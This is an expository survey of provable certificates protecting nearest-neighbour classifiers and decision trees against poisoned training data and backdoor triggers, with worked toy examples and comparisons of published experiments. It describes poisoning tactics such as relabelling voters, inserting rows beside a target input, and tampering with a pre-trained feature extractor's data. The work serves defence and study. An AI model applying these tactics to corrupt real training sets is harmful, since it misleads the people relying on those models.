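# Certified robustness of nearest-neighbour classifiers and decision trees against poisoned training data

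## Poisoned training sets and what a certificate promises

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds, removes or alters training examples to change the trained model's predictions, either in general or only on a few chosen inputs. Such attacks are possible wherever people train models on data from sources they don't control, such as crowdsourced labels, public repositories or user uploads. Many defences try to find and discard the bad examples, or to train in a way that reduces their effect. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, point out that these defences are often heuristics, and that attacks tailored to a particular defence have broken them.

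A certificate is a stronger defence, a proof that no attack within a stated budget changes the prediction for one given input. Such a proof is hard to get for most models because every training row influences every parameter. It is easier for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which predict by a vote among a few training rows, and for decision trees, whose predictions depend on the training set only through counts.

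### Two classifiers on thirteen points

A toy training set adapted from *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2019) illustrates both poisoning and what a certificate promises. It has thirteen points on a number line. The points at 1, 2, 3, 7, 8, 9 and 10 are white, and those at 0, 4, 11, 12, 13 and 14 are black. The task is to predict the colour of a new point at 5.

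The k-nearest-neighbours classifier (kNN) finds the k training points closest to the input and takes a majority vote among their labels. With k = 5, the voters for the point at 5 are 4, 3, 7, 2 and 8, and white wins four votes to one. The radius-nearest-neighbours classifier (rNN) lets every training point within distance r vote. With r = 3, the same five points vote and the result is the same. Neither method has a training phase in the usual sense. The distance can be between features extracted from an image by another model. With good features, both methods can match the accuracy of much more complex learners, according to *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2020).

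A decision tree instead asks a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the input. The standard learning algorithm is greedy: it picks the single question that best separates the classes, splits the training set accordingly, and repeats the procedure on each part until it reaches a depth limit or a part holds only one class. "Best" needs a measure of how mixed a set is. A common one is Gini impurity,

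$$\text{ent}(T)=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the share of class $i$ in the set $T$. The score of a question is the impurity of each of the two resulting parts, weighted by its size and added up, and the learner takes the question with the lowest score. On the toy set the winner is "is x at most 10?". It leaves seven white and two black points on one side (impurity about 0.35, times nine points, so about 3.1) and four black points on the other (impurity zero). The undivided set would score about 6.5. If the tree stops after one question, 5 lands in the part that is seven-ninths white, and the prediction is white.

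An attacker can make kNN classify 5 as black by relabelling the points at 3 and 7, which turns a 4–1 vote into 2–3. A tree has no fixed set of voters, and relabelling can change which question it uses to split the data, so any proof about trees has to account for such changes. If the attacker relabels 7, 8 and 9 as black, the question with the lowest score becomes "is x at most 3?", which puts 5 in a part with eight black points and one white.

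### What the attacker may do

Every certificate applies only to a specified set of changes to the training data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses the most general set in common use, which lets the attacker insert or remove a bounded number of training examples. Allowing only insertion models an attacker who submits data through a public upload form, while allowing only deletion models one who suppresses records.

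Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, work with replacement, where the attacker swaps up to n rows for others and the size of the training set stays fixed. They separate two cases. In the first the new rows are arbitrary points of the input domain. In the second each changed row must stay near the original:

$$\|x^{(i)}-\tilde x^{(i)}\|_p\le\epsilon,\qquad \|y^{(i)}-\tilde y^{(i)}\|_q\le\nu,$$

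for at most n rows i, with x the features and y the label. Setting ν to zero gives the "clean-label" attack, in which the attacker nudges features and leaves the labels alone. Setting ε to zero gives label flipping, in which the attacker corrupts labels and nothing else.

Backdoor attacks add a second stage to poisoning. The attacker plants a pattern, the trigger, in some training inputs and relabels them, then later shows the trained model an input with the same pattern. A certificate can account for this by giving the change to the test input its own budget. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) uses four budgets, which limit how many rows the attacker corrupts, how far the features of each may move, how far its label may move, and how far the test input may move. It therefore certifies a region of budget combinations,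 whereas earlier work usually reports a single number. It does not cover attackers who insert or delete rows.

The other way is to treat the triggered input like any other input. A certificate for it shows that the poisoned model gives it the same label as the clean model would. That defeats the backdoor only if the trigger by itself doesn't fool the clean model, an assumption that *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states explicitly. Jia and colleagues tested a white square in the corner of the image, 5×5 pixels on the handwritten digits of MNIST and 10×10 on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy was about the same with the trigger as without it, because the square didn't change what the clean classifier predicted. A trigger that covered half the image could well change that prediction.

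These distinctions matter even in a dataset of thirteen points. The table gives the fewest changes that turn the prediction for 5 from white to black when tied votes go to white.

| Permitted change | kNN, k = 5 | rNN, r = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Flip labels | 2 | 2 |
| Replace rows | 2 | 2 |
| Insert rows | 2 | 4 |
| Delete rows | 5 | 4 |

Insertion is so effective against kNN because the number of voters is fixed. A new black point next to the input therefore replaces a white voter, whereas in rNN it only adds one black vote. Deletion is less effective against kNN because the next nearest point replaces a deleted white voter, and here that point is usually white too.

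### One altered row, counted once or twice

Papers measure the size of an attack in different ways, and the resulting numbers look more comparable than they are. Let a be the number of rows in the poisoned set that were not in the clean one, and b the number of clean rows that have gone missing. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, use the symmetric difference, a + b. Altering a row removes the old version and inserts a new one, so it counts as two, and so does a flipped label. Jia and colleagues define the poisoning size of a set D* relative to the clean set D as

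$$S(D,D^*)=\max\{|D|,|D^*|\}-|D\cap D^*|,$$

which works out to the larger of a and b. An altered row counts once.

The larger of a and b is at most their sum and at least half of it. A certificate for a symmetric difference of ρ therefore covers ρ/2 altered rows, rounded down, and a certificate for e changes in the sense of Jia and colleagues covers a symmetric difference of at least e, and sometimes more. In the table, two replacements defeat rNN, which is an attack of size two by Jia and colleagues' count and four by symmetric difference. Levine and Feizi certify at least half of the CIFAR-10 test images against nine insertions or deletions, so the predictions for those images are also safe against four altered training images.

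Levine and Feizi's figure against label flips on the same dataset is 392. The gap arises mostly because the defender can trust the features of every training image, and learn from all of them, when only labels can change. Counting each flip as one change, as they do in that setting, explains little of the gap. A certified radius therefore means very little without its attack model.

### Certificates, radii and certified accuracy

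M(D, x) denotes the label that a learner M, trained on D, gives to the input x. A certificate at budget e is a proof that M(D*, x) = M(D, x) for every training set D* within distance e of D. The certified radius of x is the largest e for which a given method delivers such a proof. It may be smaller than the true radius, which is the largest e for which the equality holds for every such D*. Mohgaonkar and colleagues instead reserve the term "certified radius" for the true radius, and call a certificate exact when it reaches that value.

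A method is sound if it never certifies a prediction that an attack within the budget could change. It is complete if it certifies every prediction that no such attack can change. A method must be sound to prove anything, while completeness is desirable but not essential. In the kNN example under deletion, the true radius for the point at 5 is four, because changing the prediction takes five deletions. A method that looks only at the 4–1 vote, and assumes that each deletion turns a white vote into a black one, certifies a radius of only one, so it is sound but incomplete. Closing such gaps can take a lot of computation. Sosnin and colleagues write the attack, the whole course of gradient-based training and the final test as one optimisation problem. They solve it to the global optimum, which makes their method sound and complete. Problems of that type are NP-hard in general, and so far the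 method has achieved exact certification only for small linear models.

The definition also treats M as a function, so the same training set must always yield the same prediction. Sosnin and colleagues fix the starting parameters and the order of the data, and their guarantee holds for that random seed. Jia and colleagues replace kNN's usual random choice between equally distant neighbours with a fixed ranking. For decision trees, Drews and colleagues instead give a proof that covers both questions when two tie for the best score.

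A certificate covers one prediction and doesn't guarantee that the prediction is right. Rosenfeld (2020) points out in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* that if a certified prediction is wrong, it would also have been wrong without the attack. He thinks this is the right guarantee for loan or parole decisions, where somebody might tamper with the data to force a particular outcome. Older work, including Steinhardt and colleagues (2017), instead bounds average accuracy, assuming that the test data and the clean training data come from similar distributions. Such a bound can hold even if the attacker causes the one misclassification he wanted.

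Jia and colleagues define certified accuracy as the lowest test accuracy that any attack of size at most e can force. Trying every attack to find this minimum is infeasible, so experiments report a lower bound, which is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and for which it also has a certificate at budget e. The bound is pessimistic because it treats each test input separately, as if the attacker could use a different poisoned training set for each one. Suppose a test set has two inputs, both classified correctly, and an attacker can spoil either prediction but not both with the same poisoned set. Individual certificates then give a lower bound of zero, although the true worst-case accuracy is one half.

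### When the defender holds only the poisoned set

The definition so far starts from the clean set D, but a real defender has only the observed set and doesn't know whether anyone has altered it. For most attack models this doesn't matter, because the distance between sets is symmetric. Under label flips, symmetric difference and the measure S, if the observed set is within e of the clean one, then the clean one is within e of the observed one. The defender can therefore compute the certificate on the observed set. If it holds at budget e, every set within e of the observed one gives the same label, including the clean set if the attack stayed within that budget.

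Insertion alone isn't symmetric, and there the proof has to run backwards. Drews and colleagues suppose that up to n rows of the observed set T came from an attacker, and consider

$$\Delta_n(T)=\{T'\subseteq T:\ |T\setminus T'|\le n\},$$

every set left after the removal of at most n suspect rows. If all of them lead to the same label for x, the attacker's contribution made no difference, and the defender never has to find out which rows were bad. For the thirteen points and n = 2 there are 78 + 13 + 1 = 92 such sets, and the one-question tree calls 5 white on all of them. For a thousand points and n = 10 there are about 10²³, which is why anyone needs a proof method at all. The argument doesn't reach an attacker who also altered or deleted genuine rows, since the clean set is then no longer a subset of the observed one.

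Poison can still use up the defender's safety margin without changing the prediction. Suppose the attacker inserts one black point at 5 in the toy set. kNN still predicts white, now by three votes to two, but one more insertion would overturn the prediction, so the defender can certify nothing and cannot tell that the attack failed. In general, e changes can lower the true radius by as much as e, so a prediction needs a true radius of 2e on the clean data to guarantee a radius of e on the poisoned data. Experiments normally measure certified accuracy on clean benchmark sets, so their curves are more favourable than those a defender with tampered data would see.

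### Smoothing, with and without the noise

Some of the methods for these classifiers come from randomized smoothing, which researchers first developed against attacks on test inputs. The defender adds random noise to the input many times, classifies each noisy copy, and predicts the label that wins most often. A small change to the input shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so a label that wins by a wide margin still wins after any change within some radius, which grows with the margin. Rosenfeld treated training and prediction together as one function whose input includes the training set. Adding noise to the training labels then yields certificates against label flips. The defender usually has to estimate the share of noisy votes by sampling, so the certificate holds only with high probability, and each of the thousands of samples requires training a model from scratch.

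"De-randomized" smoothing avoids the sampling, and the term covers two different ideas. One keeps the noise and calculates its effect. This is simple for kNN on the toy set, because only the labels of the five voters matter. If each label flips with probability 0.2, there are 32 possible patterns of flips, and adding up the probabilities of those in which white wins gives 0.84992. Rosenfeld does something similar for linear least-squares classifiers, which compare a fixed weighted sum of the training labels with a threshold. A standard inequality bounds the probability that the noise pushes the sum across the threshold. The bound is not the exact probability, but it holds with certainty.

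The other idea replaces the noise with a fixed, finite set of cases. Levine and Feizi cut the training set into disjoint parts, train one model on each and let the models vote, whereas the randomized counterpart would train each model on its own random sample. For a set of 60,000 examples, with 50 labels per model and 200 flipped labels, they calculate that the attack reaches 15.4% of the models trained on random samples and at most 16.7% of those trained on disjoint parts. Disjoint parts are therefore slightly more exposed to the attack, but they make the certificate deterministic and require only a finite number of models.

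Few deterministic certificates still exploit how a particular learner works. Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, sorted sixteen poisoning and backdoor certificates, including their own. Eleven treat the model as a black box. Of the other five, two are for decision trees, one for nearest neighbours, one for naive Bayes (a simple probabilistic classifier), and one, their own, for support vector machines and very wide neural networks. Since then, Sosnin and colleagues have added an exact method for small linear models, and Mohgaonkar and colleagues have added a method for label flips that runs in polynomial time but is exact only for networks of infinite width.

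## Certifying nearest neighbours by counting votes

In a nearest-neighbour vote, one poisoned row can corrupt at most one voter. Jia and colleagues turn this into a certificate that needs only two vote counts. Let $s_a$ be the number of votes for the winning label a and $s_b$ the number for the runner-up b, so that $s_a-s_b$ is the vote margin. Let t be 1 if a would win a tie with b, and 0 if b would win it. Both kNN and rNN then keep their prediction for every poisoned training set of size at most

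$$e^*=\left\lceil\frac{s_a-s_b+t}{2}\right\rceil-1.$$

Size means the measure S from the first section, under which an altered row counts once, like an inserted or a deleted one.

### From poisoned rows to lost votes

An attack of size e adds at most e new rows to the training set and removes at most e old ones. In rNN, each new row within distance r adds one vote and each removed row within that distance takes one away, so no label can gain or lose more than e votes.

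In kNN the number of voters is fixed, so every row that leaves the neighbourhood is replaced by another. The attacker's edits can also push clean rows out of the neighbourhood or let others in, but not both, because the clean rows that remain in the data keep their order by distance. If no clean row enters, all the arrivals are the attacker's own rows, at most e of them. If no clean row is pushed out, all the departures are rows that the attacker removed, again at most e. Arrivals and departures are equal in number, so at most e of the k voters change in either case.

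In the worst case, each changed vote goes from a to b, which lowers the margin by two. After an attack of size e, the margin is at least $s_a-s_b-2e$. The prediction stands if this bound is positive, or if it is zero and a wins ties. The formula gives the largest e for which that holds.

The attacker can't make a third label win with fewer changes than b needs. A third label starts with no more votes than b, and if several labels share second place, b is the one that ranks highest in ties. The only case that needs separate checking is a label one vote behind b that would win a tie with a when b would lose one. The attacker needs exactly as many changes to make that label win as to make b win.

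Suppose k is 5,000, with 4,000 votes for a, 600 for b and the rest spread over other labels. The margin is 3,400, so the certified radius is 1,699, or 1,700 if ties go to a. An attacker who relabels 1,700 of a's voters as b brings both labels to 2,300 votes, and the tie rule decides the prediction. Even a unanimous neighbourhood of 5,000 gives a radius of only 2,499 or 2,500, so k limits the radius that kNN can certify.

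### Why equal distances need a fixed order

The argument for kNN assumed that clean rows keep their order. That assumption fails if the classifier breaks distance ties at random, as kNN usually does. In the thirteen-point set from the first section, with k = 8 and an input at 5, the points at 0 and 10 are tied for the last place. One is black and the other is white, so white wins by 7–1 or 6–2, depending on the random draw. If hundreds of rows were tied at the boundary distance, a new draw could change many votes without any attack.

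Jia and colleagues rank the training rows once and break every distance tie in favour of the higher-ranked row. The ranking can come from a cryptographic hash such as SHA-1, computed from each row's features and label. Poisoned rows must not affect the order among clean ones. A shuffle seeded with the contents of the whole training set would also be deterministic, but changing a single row could reorder all the others. The attacker may search for poisoned rows whose hashes win every tie, but this doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that every poisoned row gets into the neighbourhood.

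In their experiments, Jia and colleagues ranked rows by index instead, which is safe only if the attacker can't reorder the data. In *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning*, Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021) let the attacker also reorder the poisoned set. Against such an attacker, the defender must rank rows by content.

### Where the bound is exact and where it is loose

Jia and colleagues prove that their radius is safe but don't claim that it is the largest possible, though it is for an attacker who can relabel rows. Relabelling e* + 1 of a's voters as b changes the prediction, because each relabelling reduces the margin by two and leaves the neighbourhood unchanged (ties at its edge aside). Replacing a voter with a new row next to the input has the same effect. So the certificate is sound and complete against replacement, and against the full set of attacks that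 S measures, in which the attacker may remove up to e rows and add up to e others. Gao and colleagues treat these two kinds of attack as essentially equal in power, except that replacement preserves the size of the training set.

The bound can be loose against weaker attackers. Suppose kNN uses k = 5, the attacker can only insert rows, and the five voters have the labels a, a, a, b, b from nearest to farthest. The margin is 1, so the formula gives a radius of 0, but the true radius is 2. Two inserted rows with label b, placed right next to the input, push out the two farthest voters, which already had label b, so the vote is still 3–2 for a. A third such insertion displaces an a and changes the result to b.

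An exact test for insertion is easy, but it requires the voters' order by distance as well as their number. After m insertions next to the input, the k − m nearest old voters remain. The defender counts the votes for a and b among those, adds m to b's total, and finds the largest m at which a still wins, repeating this for each rival label. In the example with 4,000 votes against 600, the true radius under insertion is between 1,699 and 2,499 if ties go to b. It is 1,699 if the farthest voters all have label a, and 2,499 if the 1,000 voters for other labels are the farthest.

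Deletion requires looking beyond the k-th neighbour, because the next rows move up to fill the gaps. With two classes, deleting m of a's voters draws in m more rows, so the defender counts both labels among the k + m nearest rows and subtracts m from a's total. In the thirteen-point set with k = 5, the nine nearest rows to the input are seven white and two black, so white still wins 3–2 after four deletions. Four is the true radius given earlier, but the formula certifies only one. If all the rows just outside the neighbourhood had been black, each deletion would have reduced white's margin by two votes, just as relabelling does. The vote counts among the k neighbours are the same in both situations, so no formula based on them alone could certify more.

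rNN is simpler. Insertion alone or deletion alone takes only one vote off the margin per row, so the radius is about twice what the formula gives. With 4,000 votes against 600 and ties going to b, it is 3,399 instead of 1,699. A defender who can rule out altered rows, perhaps because the existing records carry signatures, should use that figure.

### Certifying several test points together

For rNN, Jia and colleagues consider a group of test points jointly, which recovers some of the certified accuracy lost when each point is certified individually. The method requires the classifier to predict a different label for each point in the group.

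Suppose rNN correctly gives one test point label 1 and another label 2. Label 3 is the runner-up for both and wins ties, both margins are 5, and the budget is 3. The attacker can change either prediction by relabelling three voters, which takes the margin from 5 to −1. To change both, the attacker can insert three rows with label 3. If the test points are close together, these rows may lie within distance r of both, which lowers each margin to 2. The attacker must then remove two voters for label 1 and two for label 2. Each row has only one label, so this takes four separate removals, which exceeds the budget. At least one prediction therefore survives, and certified accuracy on the pair is at least one half, whereas individual certificates would give zero.

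The general bound uses the same accounting. It lets the attacker's e insertions count against every test point in the group, and makes the attacker pay separately for removals. For a correctly classified test point i, the number of removals needed is at least

$$c_i=\max\bigl(s_{a_i}-s_{b_i}-e+t_i,\;0\bigr),$$

and for a test point that the clean classifier already gets wrong, $c_i=0$. With the m points of the group in descending order of cost, the attacker does best to start from the cheap end. Let w be the smallest starting position from which the remaining costs fit the budget:

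$$w=\min\Bigl\{w'\ge 1:\ \sum_{i=w'}^{m}c_i\le e\Bigr\}.$$

The certified accuracy on the group is then at least (w − 1)/m. Jia and colleagues sort the points by margin alone, without the tie term $t_i$. If two points have equal margins but only one of their labels wins its tie, this order can misplace the point with the smaller $c_i$ and overstate the bound. Sorting by $c_i$ avoids this.

Suppose the budget is 1,000 and four correctly classified points have different labels and margins of 1,800, 1,700, 1,600 and 1,400. Ties go against the winner, so a point is safe on its own only if its margin is above 2,000, and none of the four is. Changing their predictions requires 800, 700, 600 and 400 removals, respectively. The two smallest numbers add up to 1,000, so the attacker can change at most two predictions, and half of the group is certifiably correct.

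### How ISLAND forms the groups

To cover a whole test set, the defender divides it into groups, computes the bound for each group, and averages the bounds, weighted by group size. Each bound assumes the attacker can use the full budget on that group, so the average is still a safe lower bound. Any division works as long as the predicted labels within a group differ, which limits a group to ten points on MNIST and CIFAR-10 because they have ten classes. Some divisions give higher bounds than others, and a random one wastes places on points that no grouping can help.

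Jia and colleagues call their method ISLAND, for "isolation and division". It first compares each correctly classified point's margin, plus its tie term, with the budget e. If the sum is at most e, insertions alone can change the prediction, and grouping the point with others cannot certify it. If the sum is above 2e, the prediction is safe without grouping. ISLAND puts each point in these two ranges, and each misclassified point, in its own group. Joint certification can therefore help only correctly classified points whose sum is above e but at most 2e.

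ISLAND divides those remaining points greedily. It takes the point with the highest removal cost from each label, groups these points, and repeats until none is left. This did better than random division in the experiments, but it isn't always the best choice. For example, suppose the attacker has a budget of 1,000 and there are two labels, one with points whose removal costs are 900 and 300, the other with points whose removal costs are 800 and 200. ISLAND pairs 900 with 800 and 300 with 200. The attacker can then change one prediction in the first pair and both in the second, so only one of the four points is certified. Pairing 900 with 200 and 800 with 300 would certify two, because changing both predictions in either pair would cost 1,100. Jia and colleagues list better grouping as future work.

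### Why the joint argument fails for kNN

In rNN, a label loses votes only when the attacker removes or alters one of its voters. A label in kNN can also lose a vote when an inserted row pushes one of its voters out of the k nearest, which makes it harder to account for removals separately.

Suppose k = 7 and two test points are close together. The nearest neighbour of each has label 3. The other six have label 1 for one test point and label 2 for the other, so both margins are again 5. Inserting three rows with label 3 near both test points pushes the three farthest voters out of each neighbourhood. Both votes change from 6–1 to 3–4, so the same three insertions change both predictions without any removals.

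Analysing kNN exactly and jointly over a test set is probably infeasible for large problems. According to *Training-Time Attacks against k-Nearest Neighbors* (2022), computing an optimal attack is NP-hard even when the attacker adds a single point and targets one class. The best place for a poisoned point is obvious for one test input, but over a test set each candidate position affects many neighbourhoods at once. The paper's exact algorithm handles a single added point and takes exponential time in the worst case, though it can stop early and return the best attack found. *Geometric Algorithms for k-NN Poisoning* (2023) gives an approximation algorithm with a proven guarantee for label flips with two classes. Such attacks complement certificates, since a successful attack puts an upper limit on the accuracy that can be certified.

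Joint certification has since spread to other classifiers. In *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) describe the rNN certificate as the only earlier joint certificate against poisoning, and note that it depends on rNN's geometry. Their method is for bagging, which trains many models on random samples of the training set and combines their predictions by vote. It solves an integer program to find the largest number of test predictions that an attacker can change together. The program has one yes-or-no variable per training row, which records whether the attacker changes that row. Because the problem is NP-hard, Chen and colleagues also split the test set into blocks and add up the results. Larger blocks give tighter bounds but take more computation, and blocks of one point are equivalent to individual certification. Unlike the groups for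 rNN, these blocks may contain several points with the same predicted label.

### The experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Jia and colleagues described each image by a histogram of oriented gradients (HOG), a standard method that counts how often edges run in each direction in small patches. They measured the distance between two images by summing the absolute differences between their features. Earlier work on bagging had used a pre-trained model to extract features. Jia and colleagues avoided such models in their main comparison because an attacker may have poisoned them too, a risk HOG avoids because it involves no training.

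They set k to 5,000 on both datasets, and r to 4 on MNIST and 20 on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 has exactly 5,000 training images per class, so a vote could be unanimous only if the nearest 5,000 images were the whole class. Smaller values of k or r gave better accuracy without an attack, but certified accuracy then fell faster as the budget grew. Gao and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they attacked real models. Methods with high standard accuracy, such as convolutional networks, were more vulnerable to poisoning aimed at a single input. They suggest that complex models fit the training data more closely and are therefore easier to mislead at a given point.

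Jia and colleagues compared nearest neighbours with bagging and with Levine and Feizi's partition aggregation. For a fair comparison, they kept k at 5,000 and adjusted the other methods until all had similar accuracy without an attack.

| Setting | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| k in kNN | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| r in rNN | 4 | 21 |
| Images per bagging model (1,000 models) | 20 | 300 |
| Parts in partition aggregation | 2,500 | 500 |

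With 1,000 poisoned MNIST images, rNN had a certified accuracy 22.9% higher than bagging and 40.8% higher than partition aggregation. Jia and colleagues don't say whether these are percentage points, but they must be, because partition aggregation can't certify any predictions with this many poisoned images. An altered image can move from one part of the training data to another, so 1,000 alterations can corrupt 2,000 of the 2,500 models, while even a unanimous vote tolerates only about 1,250 corrupted models. rNN's certified accuracy must therefore have been 40.8%, and bagging's 17.9%.

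Joint certification accounted for 15.1 points of rNN's result at the same budget. By subtraction, individual certificates alone would have given about 25.7%. So roughly two thirds of rNN's lead over bagging came from certifying test points together, and the rest from the vote counts. This fits the reported finding that rNN overtakes kNN when the budget is large, since kNN can't use joint certification.

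Both nearest-neighbour methods also came out ahead on CIFAR-10, although Jia and colleagues report this only as curves. They attribute the lead to joint certification and to the number of voters each poisoned row can corrupt, which is one in kNN and rNN but several in the other methods. The total number of voters also matters. With 500 parts, partition aggregation can't certify any input against more than about 125 altered images, however good its models are, whereas the limit for kNN with k = 5,000 is about 2,500. The defender could raise the limit for partition aggregation by dividing the training set into more parts, but each model would then learn from fewer than the current 100 images.

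### Better features, and the assumption behind them

The certified radius depends only on the vote margin, so it grows when more of the nearest neighbours belong to the right class. Jia and colleagues tested this by replacing the HOG features with features from CLIP, an image model that OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. They kept k at 5,000 and used the same theorem. With 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, kNN's certified accuracy rose by 43.0%, presumably again in percentage points, which was their largest gain.

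But the gain depends on assuming that nobody has poisoned the feature extractor, an assumption that is unnecessary with HOG. The certificate covers changes to the 50,000 labelled images but not to the 400 million pairs. If an attacker tampered with those pairs so that the extractor placed a particular photograph of a dog among the cats, the photograph's neighbours, all clean, would vote almost unanimously for "cat". The defender would then obtain a large certified radius for a prediction that the attacker chose.

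In *FCert*, Wang, Zou and Jia (2024) make the same assumption for a related method. They take the extractor to come from a trusted provider such as OpenAI, Meta or Google, but acknowledge that researchers have compromised such models through their pre-training data. The targeted attacks they cite can change the features of only a few chosen inputs, while the untargeted one requires control of the entire pre-training set. They consider the threat limited because they aim for a lower bound on accuracy over many test inputs. That is reasonable for average accuracy, but less reassuring for somebody who relies on the certificate for one particular input, which could be one of those targeted.

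The defender can avoid this problem if the attacker can change only labels. Mohgaonkar and colleagues point out that the defender can then replace the outside model with self-supervised learning on the training images, which uses no labels.

### How the results have held up

Jia and colleagues released this work in 2020 and presented it at the AAAI conference in February 2022. The methods they compared against have improved since. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), changing only the data augmentation doubled the certified robustness of partition aggregation on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs. Data augmentation adds altered copies of each image, which help a model learn more from a small part of the training set. The nearest-neighbour methods may therefore have lost some or all of their lead on CIFAR-10.

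Direct comparisons with kNN have continued in few-shot classification, where the user has only a few labelled examples per class and relies on a pre-trained feature extractor. Wang and colleagues' method, FCert, uses distances instead of votes. For each class, it measures the distance from the test input to every example, discards a fixed number of the largest and smallest distances, and averages the rest. It then predicts the class with the smallest average.

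The certificate for FCert is also based on the worst case. Suppose a class has five examples at distances 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and FCert drops one from each end. The average of the middle three is 3. An attacker who controls one example can raise this average most by moving the nearest example to the far end, which makes it (3 + 4 + 5)/3 = 4. The certificate holds if the winning class's average distance, after its largest possible increase, is still smaller than every other class's after its largest possible decrease. Wang and colleagues prove that the certificate is tight, meaning that with one more poisoned example, some attack can change the prediction or force a tie. They tested FCert on three image datasets with features from CLIP and from Meta's DINOv2, and it certified more than kNN, bagging and partition aggregation throughout.

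Counting votes discards information about distance, so in kNN a clean example counts for one vote whether it is barely among the k nearest or almost identical to the input. FCert uses the distances themselves. If the right class is much closer than any other, FCert's averages can stay far apart even after the attacker has moved some of them. FCert's threat model is also slightly narrower, since the poisoned set must still have the same number of examples in every class. Wang and colleagues justify this by noting that the user chooses how many to collect.

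*Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025) repeats the comparison with CLIP features, five classes and ten examples per class. The paper's own method, LeFCert, extends FCert with CLIP's representation of the class names. The table gives certified accuracy when the attacker may alter three of the fifty examples.

| Dataset | kNN | Partition aggregation | FCert | LeFCert |
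|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS (small photographs) | 48% | 60% | 72% | 96% |
| tieredImageNet | 56% | 66% | 70% | 92% |
| CUB-200-2011 (birds) | 46% | 66% | 66% | 84% |

kNN comes last in every row, but the figures need some care. Each rests on 50 test images, so a single image is worth two percentage points. Partition aggregation also gets more favourable treatment here than it did from Jia and colleagues. Lai and colleagues assume that an altered example corrupts only one model, which is right only if the example stays in the same part after the change. If it can move, three alterations may corrupt six models. With ten parts, as in Wang and colleagues' experiments with ten examples per class, not even a unanimous vote survives that, and kNN would come out ahead of partition aggregation. The gap between kNN and LeFCert, on the other hand, is far too large to be an accident of sampling.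 Part of it comes from extra information, since LeFCert uses class names that the attacker can't poison.

The certified accuracy of all four methods falls to zero at five altered examples. In kNN with k = 10, five corrupted voters can at least tie with the other five, so the maximum number of alterations that can be certified is four, compared with about 2,500 in the earlier experiments. These results provide little evidence about training sets with thousands of examples per class, where kNN can use a very large neighbourhood.

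Joint certification also helped in this setting. Lai and colleagues tried every way of dividing the attacker's budget among the classes and found the one that endangered the most test points at once. With four altered examples, joint certification raised LeFCert's certified accuracy from 71% to 85% on tieredImageNet and from 15% to 31% on CiteSeer, a network of scientific papers linked by citations.

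Jia and colleagues offered their MNIST and CIFAR-10 results as a standard baseline for later defences. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) uses the same two datasets to evaluate certificates for models trained with added noise. Its poisoning experiments compare these certificates with partition aggregation and an earlier analysis of noisy training, but not with nearest neighbours.

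## Certifying nearest neighbours when k is chosen from the data

The vote-count certificate treats k as a constant, but people often choose k by trying many values on the training set and keeping the one that makes the fewest mistakes. An attacker with rows in that training set can influence the choice.

The standard way to choose k is p-fold cross-validation. The learner divides the training rows into p groups of about equal size. For each candidate k, it classifies the rows in each group by their k nearest neighbours in the other groups. It then keeps the k with the lowest average misclassification rate across the groups.

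### How one row can change k

This example uses the same thirteen points, with 1 and 5 as the candidates for k. Each point forms its own group, and when two neighbours are equally far away, the one with the smaller number counts as nearer. The table shows the results with and without the black point at 11.

| Training set | Errors with k = 1 | Errors with k = 5 | Chosen k | Prediction for 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
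| All thirteen points | 4 | 3 | 5 | white |
| Without the point at 11 | 3 | 5 | 1 | black |

The black points at 12, 13 and 14 cause the change. Each has three black points among its five nearest neighbours, and one of those three is the point at 11. Without that point, the majority is white for all three, so k = 5 makes three new mistakes. The learner then selects k = 1, which classifies 5 as black because its nearest neighbour is the black point at 4.

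So if an attacker inserted the point at 11, the clean data would have given the opposite prediction. That point isn't among the nine nearest to the input, so it isn't one of the five voters. With k fixed at 5, the prediction stays white after any four deletions, but when k is chosen from the data, a single deletion can change it.

Li, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN*, distinguish direct influence, where poisoned rows change the vote, from indirect influence, where they change the k that the learner chooses. They call it unsound to check only the rows near the input, as Jia and colleagues do. That criticism applies when the learner tunes k on the data under attack. Jia and colleagues set k to 5,000 themselves, and their theorem holds for that classifier. A defender can prevent indirect influence by fixing k in advance or by tuning it on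 data that the attacker can't reach.

### Bounding the error of every candidate

*Proving Robustness of KNN Against Adversarial Data Poisoning* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2022) presents a verifier that covers both the choice of k and the vote. It uses the removal model of Drews and colleagues, so the verifier must show that every possible clean set, formed by removing up to n suspect rows, leads to the same prediction.

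Enumeration would mean repeating the cross-validation for every possible clean set. On MNIST, choosing k once can take half an hour, and there are roughly 10⁵³⁰ ways to remove up to 180 of the 60,000 rows. In the talk accompanying *Verifying the Robustness of KNNs against Data-Poisoning Attacks* (2022), Li and colleagues explained that they avoid this by computing, for each candidate k, a range that contains its cross-validation error on every possible clean set.

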